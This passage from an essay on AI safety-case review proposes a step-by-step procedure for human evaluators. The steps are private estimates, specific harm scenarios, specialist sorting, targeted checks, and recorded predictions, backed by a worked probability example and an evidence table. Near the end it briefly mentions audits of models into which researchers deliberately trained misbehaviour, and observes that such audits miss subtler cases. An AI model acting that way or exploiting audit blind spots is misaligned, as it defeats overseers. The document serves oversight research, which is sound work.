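The evidence suggests a procedure for the evaluator, although nobody in the studies described here has tested the whole procedure. She first defines the question precisely, including what counts as serious harm and over what period. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so its reviewers had to choose a threshold themselves. She then writes down a private estimate before reading the developer's argument or talking to her colleagues.

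Next, she assumes that the system has caused harm and writes two or three specific accounts of how. "A user pasted in a patient's records and the system sent them to another customer" is specific enough to check, whereas "users misused it" would fit any system. She also lists what she doesn't know. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest that decision-makers record what they don't understand and whether it matters. They have designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them.

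A specialist who has already written his own list then sorts hers. He crosses out impossible accounts, merges those that share a cause, and matches the rest to claims in the safety case. For each remaining account, they choose a check whose result would depend on whether the account is right. For instance, an account in which someone steals records from the system is wrong if the system keeps none, and one question to the developer's engineers might settle whether it does.

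The checks probably matter most. Of the discerning reviewer's 250 serious objections, only 70 (28%) were to unsound claims. Suppose a check confirms 90% of the correct objections and 25% of the mistaken ones. Checking all 250 would then confirm 63 objections to unsound claims and 45 to sound ones, so a claim has a 58% chance of being unsound if the objection to it is confirmed. If the objection fails its check, the chance is 5%, down from the 10% she started with, so she should be more confident in the claim than she was before she objected.

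She must also be willing to report that she ran no useful check. Rae and Alexander, in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, describe safety activities that reassure people without justifying the reassurance. A premortem without follow-up checks could easily have the same effect, because the long list of worries looks like careful work.

After the checks, she makes a second private estimate. If the checks produced new evidence, she should use the second estimate, since the first is out of date. If they produced none, averaging the two is safer. She records both estimates, her reasons and the results of the checks so that someone can score the estimates later.

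| Step | Evidence for it so far |
|---|---|
| Private first estimate | Indirect: averaging separate people's guesses about dates reduced error |
| Two or three specific accounts | Direct but mixed: one contrary reason improved calibration on a quiz, and later results were weaker |
| Sorting by a specialist | Indirect: baseball fans were moved by plausible rivals but hardly by an implausible one |
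| A check on each account | Indirect: firms forecast better after looking up their revenue, and METR's question corrected a fact |
| Second estimate, averaged if there is no new evidence | Direct for quizzes, where averaging one person's two judgements helped |
| Record for scoring | Feedback alone did not improve calibration in two experiments, but nobody can measure accuracy without a record |

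Catastrophes are too rare to score, so a researcher should add predictions that will resolve within months, such as whether the next hundred tests will include a failure or whether users will report a particular fault. METR recommended in 2025 that Anthropic make more predictions about its models' performance in advance. If each review produced 20 such predictions, 14 reviews would produce 280, about as many as the earlier calculation required for a fairly reliable test. But predictions about the same system tend to be right or wrong together, so she would need more than 14 reviews.

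She could test the procedure by giving reviewers old safety cases for systems whose later history she knows and they don't. Half the reviewers would follow the procedure and half would review the cases in their usual way. Both groups would have the same number of hours. Some of the systems must have turned out to be safe, because otherwise a reviewer who objected to everything would score best. Planting flaws in sound safety cases would be quicker, but the flaws would have to be subtle. METR made this point about experiments in which auditors found misbehaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The misbehaviour was so broad and easy to trigger that finding it showed little about whether the auditors would catch anything subtler.
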